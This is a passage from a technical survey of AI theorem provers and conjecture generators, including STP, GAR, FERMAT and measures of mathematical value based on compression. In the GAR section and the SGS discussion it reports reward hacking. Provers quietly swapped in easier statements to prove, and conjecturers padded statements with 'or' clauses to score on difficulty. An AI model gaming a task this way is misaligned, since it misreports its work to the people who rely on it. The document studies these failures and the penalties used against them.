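In 48 rounds with Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5 percent of the statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2 percent for the best earlier system. The highest possible score is well below 100 percent because many of the translated statements are false. Dong and Ma examined 20 statements that STP had not proved and found only seven provable. They estimate from this sample that a perfect prover would score between 38.7 and 68.5 percent.

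They also tested the final model on three benchmarks, with 3,200 attempts per problem. It solved 65.0 percent of miniF2F, which consists mainly of school competition problems, and 23.9 percent of ProofNet, which comes from undergraduate textbooks. It solved 8 of the 644 university competition problems in PutnamBench. A prover that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting model by reinforcement learning solved 54.9 percent of miniF2F and 22.0 percent of ProofNet with the same number of attempts.

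The conjectures did supply the missing practice. In the Isabelle experiment that produced 131 correct proofs out of 2.5 million, the prover succeeded on at least 47 percent of the conjectures. Training on their proofs also helped it solve other problems. When Dong and Ma left the proofs of conjectures out of the final training, the miniF2F score fell from 61.2 to 58.3 percent and the ProofNet score from 19.5 to 17.4 percent, with 128 attempts per problem. Neither comparison removes the pass-rate rule or the elegancy filter, so the benefit may have come from choosing conjectures of the right difficulty or simply from having millions of additional problems.

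Newer provers perform much better than STP. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B at 70.5 percent on miniF2F and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B at 77.9 percent, with only 32 attempts per problem. By April 2026, according to Barkeshli and colleagues, AI systems had essentially saturated Putnam-level problem sets. The DeepSeek and Goedel provers both used a fixed collection of statements for reinforcement learning, so self-play with a trained conjecturer is evidently not the only way to improve a prover.

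### GAR: a reward for statements that almost fail

Wang and colleagues used self-play to improve those two provers further. Their system is called GAR, for generative adversarial reinforcement learning. Its conjecturer, the statement fuser, takes two problems in ordinary language and combines their main ideas into a harder one. A separate model translates the result into Lean, because language models of this size often make errors when they combine formal statements directly. The prover then makes 16 attempts. If *p* is the pass rate and *m* is the share of attempts in which the prover tried to alter the statement, the fuser's reward is

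reward = (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*) if *p* > 0, and 0 if *p* = 0

If the prover alters nothing, one success in 16 earns the fuser 15/16, or about 0.94. Eight successes earn 0.5, and sixteen earn nothing. No successes also earn nothing, so the best outcome is right next to the worst, and a fuser that aims for exactly one success will often overshoot. If the prover's true chance of success on each attempt is *q*, the expected reward without alterations is

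(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)^16

The first term is the average share of failures, and the second subtracts the cases in which all 16 attempts fail. The expression is largest when *q* is about 0.17, or one success in six attempts. A statement with a 1 percent chance of being proved on each attempt receives an average reward of 0.14, compared with 0.5 for a statement with a 50 percent chance. Moderately difficult statements therefore receive the highest rewards on average, although the highest single reward goes to a statement the prover has proved only once.

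The factor 1 − *m* guards against gaming. While reasoning at length before writing a proof, these provers sometimes replace the statement with an easier one and prove that instead. When Wang and colleagues trained a version without the penalty, the share of statements that the prover altered in at least one of its 16 attempts rose from 43 percent at the first measurement to 74 percent at the fifth. With the penalty, the share stayed below 40 percent.

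The prover is also penalized, losing half its reward for any proof that alters the statement. Wang and colleagues decided against a complete ban because it would also have suppressed the prover's ability to correct its own mistakes. The penalty limits these alterations but does not eliminate them. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 altered 7 percent of the statements before GAR training and 13 percent afterwards. These alterations can't have inflated the benchmark scores, because Wang and colleagues count every such proof as wrong.

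The fuser learned to write harder problems. Wang and colleagues tested the original Goedel prover on 50 statements sampled from each round. Its success rate fell from 29 percent on the first sample to under 8 percent on the fifth. The GAR-trained prover still proved about 22 percent of the fifth sample.

The improvement on standard tests was smaller. On miniF2F, the Goedel prover went from 77.9 to 80.3 percent after three rounds, and the DeepSeek prover from 70.5 to 74.2 percent after five, gains of six and nine problems out of 244. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the fuser fixed while the Goedel prover trained, which produced no gain. After ordinary training on existing problems, the prover solved one fewer problem than before. Both results suggest that it helps to train the fuser along with the prover, but the differences are so small that luck could account for part of the effect.

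### A random walk among theorems

Chen and Li ask when self-play should work. They represent all theorems as points in a graph and join two theorems only if every prover of a given kind would have a similar pass rate on both. In each round, the prover trains on theorems with known proofs, and the conjecturer moves from each of these to a random neighbour. The system discards any new theorem whose pass rate is too low. Because neighbours have similar pass rates, the prover can usually prove the rest, and it trains on those proofs in the next round.

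One of their examples is the discrete logarithm. Each theorem states that some power of a number *g* equals a target *h*, and its proof is the exponent. Multiplying *h* by *g* gives a neighbouring theorem whose exponent is one higher. A prover that can solve the original theorem can solve the neighbouring one by dividing the new target by *g*, finding the exponent, and adding 1.

How fast knowledge spreads depends on the shape of the graph. For any finite set of theorems, add up the number of edges at each theorem and call the total *d*. Chen and Li assume that the graph is infinite and that at least *d*/*κ* edges lead out of the set, where *κ* is a constant that works for every such set. Training is imperfect, so let *ε* be the share of the training theorems that the prover fails to learn properly. If *ε* is below 1/(2*κ*²), the number of theorems the prover knows after *t* rounds is at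 least a constant multiple of

((1 − *ε*) / (1 − 1/(2*κ*²)))^(2*t*)

This is exponential growth. An infinite line of theorems doesn't meet the condition, because a stretch of a thousand theorems has only two edges leading out of it. But suppose that every theorem has three neighbours and the graph branches forever without forming a loop. A connected set of *n* theorems then has *d* = 3*n* and *n* + 2 edges leading out, so *κ* = 3 works. With *ε* = 0.01, the formula guarantees growth of about 10 percent per round, which doubles the number of known theorems every seven or eight rounds.

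This can happen even if the theorems aren't worth knowing. One can build almost the same branching graph from a single theorem *T* and two trivial facts, *A* and *B*, by joining *T* to "*T* and *A*" and to "*T* and *B*", then extending each of these in the same way. A prover that can split a statement at "and" will prove each one about as easily as the one before. Its knowledge will grow exponentially, but only by adding useless conjunctions.

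Chen and Li recognize this problem and give increasingly complex arithmetic as an example. They propose measuring diversity by counting every theorem within a few steps of one the prover has learned. They compare two provers that have each learned six theorems. The first prover's theorems are all in one cluster of the graph, while the second's are spread over two, so the second has more theorems within reach. To train a prover like the second, the conjecturer should choose theorems from which random walks end in as many different places as possible, which it can do by favouring neighbours whose surroundings overlap as little as possible.

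Whether this remedy works depends on which edges the designer includes. If all the statements that amount to *T* are neighbours of one another, they form a single cluster, and adding more of them hardly increases diversity. If each is joined only to the statements that differ from it by one "and", as in the branching graph, they look very diverse.

The model simplifies self-play in other ways too. Its conjecturer only moves to theorems, so it never proposes anything false, and it can look up the neighbours of any theorem, whereas a real conjecturer has to learn what a related statement looks like. The set of theorems is also fixed, so no new definitions can be added. Most importantly, the system discards conjectures that are too hard but keeps those that are too easy. The proof does not use the rule that a conjecture should be barely provable, which is central to STP and GAR. The theory explains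 how a prover's knowledge can spread, but it gives no reason to treat difficulty as a guide to good problems.

### Where difficulty leads

The pass rate depends on the prover as well as on the mathematics. In an experiment in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), for example, the prover's attempts became so uniform under one training algorithm that it solved most problems either every time or never. Few conjectures fell in between, so the conjecturer received almost no reward and stopped learning.

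Even when the prover works well, a statement can be hard to prove for uninteresting reasons. Dong and Ma print three conjectures from the last round of the Lean run, hand-picked to show the quality. One sensibly generalizes a formula for the sum of a particular geometric series to any starting value between 0 and 1. Another is that the remainder when *x*^*n* − 1 is divided by *x* − 1 is at most 1. It was seeded by the theorem that *x* − 1 divides *x*^*n* − 1 exactly, which means the remainder is always 0. The conjecture is weaker than that theorem, and a filter like Graffiti's would have removed it. Dong and Ma concede that it is unusual and unlikely to appear in any collection of problems, but they think it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

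The third conjecture is that (1 + *x*)^(2*n*) ≥ 1 + *x*^*n* for every *x* between 0 and 1 and every positive whole number *n*. This is harder than its seed, which is that (1 + *x*)² ≥ 1 + *x*². But the proof uses the same method, and the result holds for every positive *x*, so the upper limit of 1 is unnecessary. An example that Dong and Ma include only to show the format is odder. It assumes that *a*, *b* and *c* are positive numbers that add up to 1, and part of its conclusion is that

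1/(*a* + *b* + *c*)² + 1/(*b* + *c* + *a*)² + 1/(*c* + *a* + *b*)² ≥ 3/4

Each term on the left is equal to 1, so the sum is 3.

Artificial problems can be useful for training, just as students learn from textbook exercises that are often artificial. They do harm when they crowd out everything else, and the clearest evidence of this comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Its system, SGS, shows the conjecturer problems that the prover has not yet solved. Besides the reward for difficulty, the conjecturer receives a second reward from a judge called the Guide. In one experiment, the researchers removed only the Guide. After about four million generations, the conjecturer began to produce many more solvable problems, but their conclusions had become long and complicated, often with many clauses joined by "or".

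Such statements probably score well because an "or" statement is true if any of its clauses is true. Adding clauses makes the statement more likely to be provable, but the prover still has to find a true one. If one clause in ten is true and the prover picks a clause at random, it will succeed in about three of 32 attempts, which is well within STP's range. The problem is as difficult as the reward requires, although the mathematics may be trivial.

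With the Guide, the conjecturer avoided this collapse and kept learning over a long run. This is good evidence that a judge can stop a conjecturer from gaming a difficulty reward. It is weaker evidence that the judge selects interesting conjectures, because the experiment tested whether training stayed stable, not whether anyone would want to read the results.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, does not train its conjecturer. It uses a fixed Gemini model to write practice problems while it works on a hard target. A fixed model can't learn to exploit the pass rate, but it can't adapt to the prover's progress either, which may be why the fixed fuser in Wang and colleagues' experiment brought no gain. AlphaProof's conjecturer has an easier task, however, because it only has to help with a particular problem that someone else has chosen.

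A third approach rewards something other than difficulty. UseFor, the system in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, adds a test of usefulness to Minimo's loop. It rates a theorem by whether later proofs use it and by how much it raises the likelihood of finding those proofs. A long "or" statement should score low on both, because knowing that at least one of ten things is true rarely helps to prove anything else.

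## FERMAT: learning a measure of interest instead of writing one, 2025

In all the systems so far, people wrote the rule for deciding what was worth pursuing. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a program search for the rule instead. Their method, EvoAbstract, writes interestingness measures and tests them in FERMAT, their environment for theory-forming programs.

### A theory as a growing graph

FERMAT is modelled on HR. It stores a theory as a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with arrows from each item to the items built from it. A definition consists of a formula, a Python function that evaluates it where possible, and lists of examples and non-examples. For "*x* divides *y*", the pair (2, 4) is an example and (2, 3) is a non-example.

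Each step adds something to the graph or tries to settle a conjecture. Nine production rules make new definitions. Unlike Minimo, FERMAT can therefore name a concept and build on it. This is one route to the primes from the function that adds 1 to a number:

| Rule | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iterate | adding 1 | addition |
| Iterate, starting from 0 | addition | multiplication |
| Exists | multiplication | *x* divides *y* (some *n* satisfies *x* × *n* = *y*) |
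| Size | divisibility | the number of divisors of *y* |
| Specialize | the number of divisors, set to 2 | the primes |

Four more rules make conjectures that one definition implies another, that two definitions are equivalent, that nothing satisfies a definition, or that only certain listed inputs satisfy it. FERMAT bans a few pointless moves, such as conjecturing that a statement implies itself.

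For number theory, FERMAT sends conjectures to Z3, an automated solver for logic and arithmetic. If Z3 finds a proof, the conjecture becomes a theorem, and if it finds a counterexample, FERMAT marks the conjecture as false. Z3 stops after two seconds if it finds neither. Z3 also helps find examples for definitions that involve "for all" or "there exists", because a program can't evaluate these by checking every number. Without these examples, FERMAT would make more trivial conjectures, such as that nothing satisfies a definition whose list of examples happens to be empty.

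### The outer reward and the inner measure

The outer reward is 1 whenever the program adds an item from a fixed list of targets, and 0 otherwise. For number theory, the list has 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, from the basic properties of divisibility to Goldbach's conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues took most of them from a training book for the US team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A second list has 67 targets about the field with 27 elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

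Some of the 180 targets define the same idea in different ways. For example, the program can define even numbers as those divisible by 2 or as those that are double another number. The researchers included these duplicates so that different routes to an idea would earn a reward.

This reward is too rare to guide individual steps, so the program relies on an inner measure, a Python function that scores any item in the current graph. The program scores every definition and samples a few, favouring high scores. It then tries a random selection of the actions these definitions allow, scores what each would produce, and picks one action, again favouring high scores. The measure has no access to the list of targets. It can use 17 features of an item and its graph, such as the item's age, its examples, the rules used to build it, and how many other items depend on it.

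### How EvoAbstract writes a measure

EvoAbstract keeps four separate populations of scoring programs, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. It runs for 64 iterations:

1. It picks a population at random and shows some of its best programs to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The model writes new versions that combine or adapt them.
2. It tests each new program in 16 episodes. In each episode, FERMAT builds a theory from the same starting definitions, using the program as its inner measure.
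3. It records the average number of targets found and adds the program to the population.
4. Every eight iterations, it asks the model to find useful subroutines in the high-scoring programs. It stores up to two per population, and the model can use them in later programs.

The first three steps amount to FunSearch, an earlier method for evolving programs with a language model. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran FunSearch on its own to see whether the stored subroutines helped.

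### Results from three starting points

The experiment used three starting theories. The smallest contained only zero, the function that adds 1, and equality. The arithmetic start replaced the function that adds 1 with one, two, addition, multiplication, divisibility and ≤. The third contained zero, one and generators of the 27-element field. Each episode lasted 60 seconds. A fixed number of steps was impractical because the time Z3 needs varies too much. The table gives the average number of targets found per episode.

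| Measure | Zero and adding 1 | Arithmetic | 27-element field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR: novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR: parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| HR: applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| HR: comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR: equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best program | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
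| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The last two rows are averages over the best programs from four runs. From the arithmetic start, the evolved measures found well over twice as many targets as any other measure. The gain came from repeated testing and revision. GPT-4o is a larger model than the one EvoAbstract used, but the programs it wrote without feedback did only slightly better on average than random actions, and worse than the comprehensibility measure. Still, 24 targets are only 13 percent of the list.

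The gain from the smallest start is less certain, because choosing the best of many programs favours lucky ones. If about 128 equally good programs each ran for 16 episodes, with scores as variable as comprehensibility's, the luckiest would score nearly two targets above its true average. FunSearch's lead over comprehensibility is exactly two targets. Luck of this size can't explain the much larger lead from the arithmetic start.

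There is no good evidence that storing subroutines improved the final score. EvoAbstract scored higher than FunSearch only from the arithmetic start, by 1.57 targets, and its four runs there had a standard deviation of 10.50. FunSearch scored higher from the other two starts, but those differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

### HR's measures in the same test

Comprehensibility, which favours concepts that take few steps to build, nearly doubled the random score. It probably helped by keeping the search close to the starting definitions, where many of the easier targets are. Adding the other measures with equal weight lowered the score.

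The poor results for novelty and parsimony are weaker evidence about HR's measures than they seem. HR gives a concept low novelty if many others sort the examples in the same way. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* defines novelty as the share of existing items with the same examples, which gives such a concept a high score. If the code follows the formula, the experiment tested the opposite of novelty. Parsimony in HR depends on the number of entries in a concept's table, but in the paper it depends on the number of variables, which hardly differs between concepts. The researchers also implemented productivity but list no separate result for it, and they didn't test HR's rule that a concept scores higher when it appears in surprising conjectures.

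### What the programs reward

One of GPT-4o's unsuccessful programs multiplies an item's number of parents in the graph by its number of children, divides by one plus the number of items used to build it, and gives the result a weight of 0.3. A definition with two parents and six children gets 0.3 × 12/3 = 1.2 from this term alone, which is above the maximum total score of 1. The program therefore keeps building on whatever it has built on before. Being a proven theorem adds only 0.01, a bonus of 0.1 multiplied by a weight of 0.1.

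FunSearch's best program from the smallest start works against this tendency. One term favours newer items by shrinking about 5 percent with each step an item ages. Another favours items that took few steps to build, as comprehensibility does, and a third penalizes definitions with many variables.

EvoAbstract's best program from the same start is a weighted sum of ten scores, most of them calculated by stored subroutines. The largest weight, 0.2, goes to the share of the graph that an item depends on or that depends on it. The subroutines make the program easier to read, but their names can be misleading. The "uniqueness" score counts the examples that are not also non-examples and divides by one plus the number of examples. No input can be both an example and a non-example, so with *n* distinct examples the score is *n*/(*n* + 1), which depends only on the number of examples.

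The successful programs also differ in how they treat an item's age. FunSearch's program favours new items, but one that EvoAbstract found for the 27-element field includes a term that grows with age. For an item built from two others, this term reaches 33 after 50 steps, compared with at most 1.3 for the term that depends on the kind of item. The programs may be different ways of steering a one-minute search rather than approximations to a single idea of interest.

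### Where the search got stuck

From the smallest start, the evolved measures led to addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors (the fourth row of the route to the primes). From the arithmetic start, they also led to powers and the primes themselves. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe several obstacles to going further.

One problem was equality, which is useful at the beginning, but the measures kept scoring it too highly, and this filled the graph with redundant or empty statements. Another was the size of the graph. Many targets depend on the primes, but by the time a run found them, the graph was so large that the program rarely chose a useful action involving them. If a graph has 300 definitions with similar scores and the program samples five at each step, it will consider the primes only about once in 60 steps. Finding a concept is therefore of little use unless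 the measure also scores it above its neighbours.

The stored subroutines helped EvoAbstract improve quickly at first, but the language model then kept reusing them and wrote less varied programs. In the runs that began from the smallest starting point and from the 27-element field, FunSearch eventually overtook EvoAbstract.

The programs also found few of the target conjectures. In the 27-element field, they defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times but never conjectured that the result is always zero. The researchers suggest this is because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than to build a definition. The time limit may also have contributed. Z3 gets two seconds per conjecture, and thirty conjectures it can't settle would use up a whole episode, so a measure can score better by steering the search away from difficult conjectures, whether or not they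 are interesting. FunSearch's best program from the smallest start gives unproved conjectures a lower rating than definitions.

### Rediscovery as a training target

Success at rediscovery is weaker evidence for a learned measure than for one written beforehand. Lenat wrote AM's scores himself and could still have been surprised by where they led. EvoAbstract and FunSearch kept the programs that found the most targets, and the researchers then judged those programs by the same targets from the same starting definitions. A fairer test would be to evolve a measure on half the targets and count how many of the other half it finds, or to evolve it in number theory and use it in the 27-element field.

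The list also limits what the search can learn to count as interesting. The researchers chose only targets that FERMAT's rules can reach, and a measure gets no credit for leading to anything off the list. If a measure led to something like HR's refactorable numbers and these weren't listed, it would get no more credit than for an empty statement about equality, and the search would have less time left to find targets. The training therefore favours measures that steer away from unfamiliar mathematics, even though a conjecture generator is supposed to find it.

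Gangloff similarly objects that FERMAT's measure is learned from a single criterion, the production of concepts, and not from what mathematicians choose to single out. He also finds that definitions are hard to judge by their form. When he compared the main definitions in Mathlib files with others, features available when a definition is written ranked the main one higher only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. FERMAT's measures can also use the number of times the program has built on a definition. This may be a better sign of value, but it is available only after the program has chosen to build on the definition.

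Barkeshli and colleagues regard FERMAT and similar systems as proof that automated discovery is possible in principle. Their final test for a new concept is whether it helps solve an open problem or leads to new directions that people go on to use. No concept from the FERMAT experiments has passed that test, and the experiments weren't designed to produce one that would.

Rediscovery is more convincing when the target is not part of the reward. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, tried this with the Euler characteristic, the number of a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. It is also 2 for any other solid without holes, but 0 for a ring-shaped one. Homology, an algebraic way of counting holes, explains the difference.

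The program received matrices describing spheres and rings divided into triangles. One agent proposed formulas that fitted the data, while an opposing agent controlled which surfaces the first was given. The first agent earned its main reward when a prover accepted a statement that had passed some checks meant to exclude trivial results. It also earned a small reward for longer statements. The system produced a statement relating holes to the Euler characteristic, although the reward did not refer to either.

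Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The formula-fitting software alone never produced either concept in 750 statements. With the full system, 5.7 percent of statements contained the number that counts holes, compared with 3.2 percent when the agents received no reward for provability. This is good evidence that the reward led the agents towards a valuable concept.

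However, the researchers had made the concept easy to reach. They supplied the matrices' dimensions, ranks and nullities as variables, and the number of holes is one nullity minus one rank. They also knew what to look for, whereas someone who had never heard of homology would have had to notice it among the other 94 percent of statements.

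## Compression and proof length as measures of mathematical value, 2024–2026

FERMAT's learned measures depended on a list of targets that people had drawn up. Several researchers have looked for a measure that needs no such list, starting from the idea that a definition or theorem is valuable if it makes a large body of mathematics shorter. A program can measure length by counting symbols, without information about which results people admire.

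Suppose a ten-symbol expression occurs five times in a text. Writing it out each time takes 50 symbols. Spelling it out once to define a one-symbol name, then using the name all five times, takes 10 + 5 = 15. In general, naming an expression of *L* symbols that occurs *n* times replaces *nL* symbols with *L* + *n*, so naming an expression that occurs only once makes the text longer.

This count leaves out a drawback of adding names. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that every abstraction shortens some proofs but gives a prover more moves to choose from at each step. If a proof takes five steps with 100 possible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰ sequences to search. Adding one good lemma that cuts the proof to four steps reduces this to about 10⁸. But if the program adds a thousand lemmas to get that one, there are 1,100⁴ sequences, or about 1.5 × 10¹², which is more than it had to search without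 any of them.

### From compression to a criterion for theorems

In the 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a general measure of interest. A learner stores its observations as a model plus whatever the model fails to explain, and an observation is interesting to the extent that it shortens the total. For example, the first hundred squares take 358 digits to write out, but a learner that notices the rule *n*² can replace them with a few symbols. The next square then brings no further gain, and random digits never bring any. Compression progress therefore has an advantage over rewarding surprise, which would keep a learner watching television static because static is always unpredictable.

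In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Malkin (2024) treat all statements provable from given axioms as the data to compress, in place of observations. A library of theorems compresses this set well if it is short and many provable statements outside it can be proved from it in at most *k* steps, for some fixed *k*. A new theorem is useful to the extent that adding it to the library improves the compression.

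The rule for addition that Yang and colleagues used to illustrate Lean shows how this works. From the definition alone, proving 0 + 1000 = 1000 takes about a thousand steps. Adding the theorem that 0 + *n* = *n* for every *n* puts all such equations one step away. Adding the single equation 0 + 1000 = 1000 takes about as many symbols but, if *k* is 10, brings only the next ten or so equations within reach. Joining many theorems into one conjunction does not improve the score either, because the conjunction is about as long as the theorems themselves.

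The criterion is much harder to apply to a real library. Nobody can list all provable statements, and most of them are uninteresting. Any new theorem puts its conjunctions with known theorems within reach, so a raw count would reward it for those too. As a related test that is easier to run, Bengio and Malkin suggest training a learner on the library and measuring how well it guesses whether unseen statements are provable. Those statements could come from part of Mathlib, or from problems selected for their teaching value or difficulty, but either choice reintroduces human selection.

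### Mathlib, written out in full

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured how much Mathlib's definitions and lemmas shorten the library. An item's wrapped length is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in its Lean source. Its unwrapped length is the number of primitive terms left after repeatedly replacing every name with what it stands for, down to Lean's core. If an item refers three times to a lemma of unwrapped length 100 and twice to one of unwrapped length 50, its own unwrapped length is 3 × 100 + 2 × 50 = 400. An item's depth is the number of layers in its longest chain of names.

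They applied this to about 464,000 items in the October 2025 version of Mathlib. The median wrapped length stayed between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth, down to about 300 layers, while the unwrapped length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest item, a statement in algebraic geometry, would unwrap to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms. Lean never has to process anything that long because it checks each lemma once, whereas the unwrapped length counts a lemma every time it is used.

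To interpret these figures, Aksenov and colleagues compare two simple systems. The first is ordinary counting. Writing 999 takes 999 symbols if the only symbol is 1, but 27 if ten and a hundred also have names (nine of each symbol). A few more names greatly extend the range. The second system is strings, where the order of the letters matters. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million letters from a two-letter alphabet. With a thousand names added, each position in the shortened text has 1,002 possible symbols, or about 2¹⁰, so most strings still need around 100,000 symbols. A small vocabulary therefore shortens numbers exponentially but typical strings only by a constant factor.

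Mathlib resembles the counting system. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics is a thin, compressible part of formal mathematics, and that most of the rest is hard to compress. Their example of something hard to compress is the statement that a particular logical formula can't be satisfied. For a typical large formula, complexity theorists expect every proof of this to be extremely long, no matter what definitions are introduced.

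Valuable mathematics may well be compressible, but a library of junk can have the same compression profile as Mathlib. Let *C*₁ be "*A* and *B*", let *C*₂ be "*C*₁ and *C*₁", let *C*₃ be "*C*₂ and *C*₂", and so on. Each definition has three symbols, but the unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer and reaches about 10⁹⁰ after 300 layers. Aksenov and colleagues did not measure a library like this. Their data show that mathematicians build in layers, but do not establish that layered mathematics is valuable.

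### Two ratios

Aksenov and colleagues turn the lengths into two scores. Suppose a theorem has these lengths:

| | Unwrapped | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 1,000 | 20 |
| Proof | 7,000 | 60 |

Reductive compression is the total unwrapped length divided by the total wrapped length, here 8,000/80 = 100. It is high where existing definitions shorten the text a lot. Deductive compression, or the proof/statement ratio, is the wrapped length of the proof divided by that of the statement, here 60/20 = 3. It is high for theorems that are short to state and long to prove. In Mathlib, these include deep theorems of algebraic geometry and category theory.

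Reductive compression is easy to inflate. The useless *C*₃₀₀ has an enormous score. In Mathlib, the minor fact that zero is an infinitesimal has a wrapped length of 8 and an unwrapped length of 3.6 × 10³¹, so it scores well just because its statement involves a deep concept. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that the score could push a program towards abstraction for its own sake, and they suggest using it as only one part of what guides a program.

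Aksenov and colleagues also propose a way to reward theorems that support other valuable ones, adapted from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. An imaginary reader moves through the library, at each step either following a reference from the current item to something it depends on or jumping to a random item, with items that score high on the two ratios more likely to be chosen. An item's final score is the share of time the reader spends on it. A plain lemma can then score well if many high-scoring theorems depend on it. This is still a proposal, and they leave comparing their scores with human judgments to future work.

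### The ratio as a stand-in for compression

The simplest of these measures is the ratio of proof length to statement length. STP discarded the 20% of its conjectures with the lowest ratios. Patel, Rammal and colleagues used the ratio as their criterion in *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (2026). According to Gangloff, they validated it against how much a theorem allows the library to be compressed.

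Compression and proof length are likely to be related. Suppose a lemma's statement has *s* symbols, its proof has *p*, and *n* later proofs need it. Without the lemma, each of those proofs has to repeat the argument, which takes *np* symbols in total. With it, the library contains the statement and proof once, plus a one-symbol reference at each use, for a total of *s* + *p* + *n*. The lemma therefore saves *np* − (*s* + *p* + *n*) symbols.

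| Statement | Proof | Ratio | Uses | Symbols saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 10 | 1 | −21 |
| 20 | 200 | 10 | 5 | 775 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 50 | 910 |

The ratio therefore indicates how much a lemma saves per use, but not how often it will be used. The third lemma has a tenth of the second one's ratio but saves more in total. A program can calculate the ratio as soon as it has a proof, but it can count uses only after the library has grown, so the ratio is a reasonable substitute for total savings if the number of uses doesn't vary too much between lemmas.

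Validation against compression can show that the ratio is a good substitute for compression, but not that compression is a good substitute for interest, because neither measure uses mathematicians' judgments. Gangloff's comparison does use such judgments, and the ratio alone ranks a theorem that mathematicians singled out above one they did not about two-thirds of the time. Gangloff reports, as Patel and colleagues do, that the ratio misses the value of connecting distant areas of mathematics.

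### Three hard cases

The dull statement about the millionth digit of π gets a huge ratio if its proof writes out the whole calculation. Counting how often a statement is used avoids this problem, since nothing else in the library is likely to need that digit. The PageRank version works less well here because the reader jumps most often to items with high scores, including this statement.

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes has the opposite problem, since its short proof gives it a low ratio. Compression doesn't help much either, because a lemma with a short proof saves little at each use. The theorem also scores poorly under Bengio and Malkin's criterion. It is only a few steps from elementary facts, so nearly everything it brings within *k* steps was already within *k* plus a few. It could still score well by being used many times, but mathematicians value it because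 it answers a question that people ask as soon as they know what a prime is, and hardly at all for the work it saves.

The third case, which Aksenov and colleagues credit to Sam Buss, is the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols. The statement stays short even when *k* is enormous, because a number like 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to write down. But Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of it within the same system must have a length of at least about the square root of *k*, which is 10⁵⁰ when *k* is 10¹⁰⁰, whatever definitions are used. Increasing *k* gives another such theorem with an even higher ratio. The statements are curious as a family, but few people would want to collect them individually.

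The ratio in this example also depends heavily on the axioms. A stronger system can often prove the weaker one consistent with a single proof. The statement for every *k* then follows in a few lines, so the ratio falls sharply even though the statement is the same.

### Whose proof, and when

Even with fixed axioms, the proof a program finds may be much longer than necessary. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a language model trained to shorten Lean proofs. The model shortened leading provers' proofs by 87 percent on miniF2F and 57 percent on PutnamBench. If two theorems each had a ratio of 30, cuts of this size would reduce one to about 4 and the other to about 13, so a ranking by raw ratio may partly reflect how much unnecessary length the prover produces on each kind of problem.

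Machine proofs aren't always longer than human ones. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that more than a third of the proofs by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's. It recommends comparing a proof's size with the variation within a reference library, or with a version of the same proof that uses no lemmas, and controlling for the tactics used to write it. A tactic is a command that makes Lean carry out a series of steps. Aksenov and colleagues count each tactic as one token because the steps it generates reflect automation more than mathematical content. With this method of counting, a tactic that calculates digits of π could prove the statement about the millionth digit in one line, and the ratio would be tiny instead of huge.

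A more basic difficulty is that a conjecture has no known proof, so the ratio can't be computed for it. Goldbach's conjecture is very short, but nobody knows whether its proof would take ten pages or ten thousand, or whether one exists. A program can use the ratio to decide which of its theorems to show people or build on, but it can't use it directly to decide which conjecture to work on next, a decision that takes more resources. A model could try to predict proof length, but it would have to learn from statements that have already been proved.

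### Forecasting further progress

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, make the same complaint about compression progress, that a learner can measure it only after doing the work. They argue that calling something interesting should mean expecting more progress from it, and they ask when past progress justifies that expectation.

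They imagine a learner that looks for shorter and shorter descriptions of its data by trying increasingly complex models. Most of the time nothing improves, but occasionally a new model makes the whole description shorter. Let *m* be the complexity in bits of the model that brought the last improvement, and *t* the complexity the search has reached since. The chance of any further improvement is then roughly

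2^−(*t* − *m*)

If the last improvement came at 30 bits and the search has reached 35, the chance is about 1 in 32. If the search has reached 40, it is about 1 in 1,000. The formula ignores a correction that depends on the length of the data and can be large for numbers as small as these. The chance depends mainly on how recently the last improvement came, and hardly at all on its size or the number of earlier improvements. Many existing methods for curious agents, however, use the size of the latest gain.

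The forecast also depends on what kind of data the learner expects. The formula holds if the probability of the data depends only on their length. If data that a short program can generate are more likely, the learner should expect more progress. For example, if the best description so far has 100 bits and the search has reached 40 bits, the chance of another improvement is about 59 times as high as under the formula, and the expected gain is about 885 times as large. But if the learner also assumes that slow programs are unlikely, it should expect almost no further progress.

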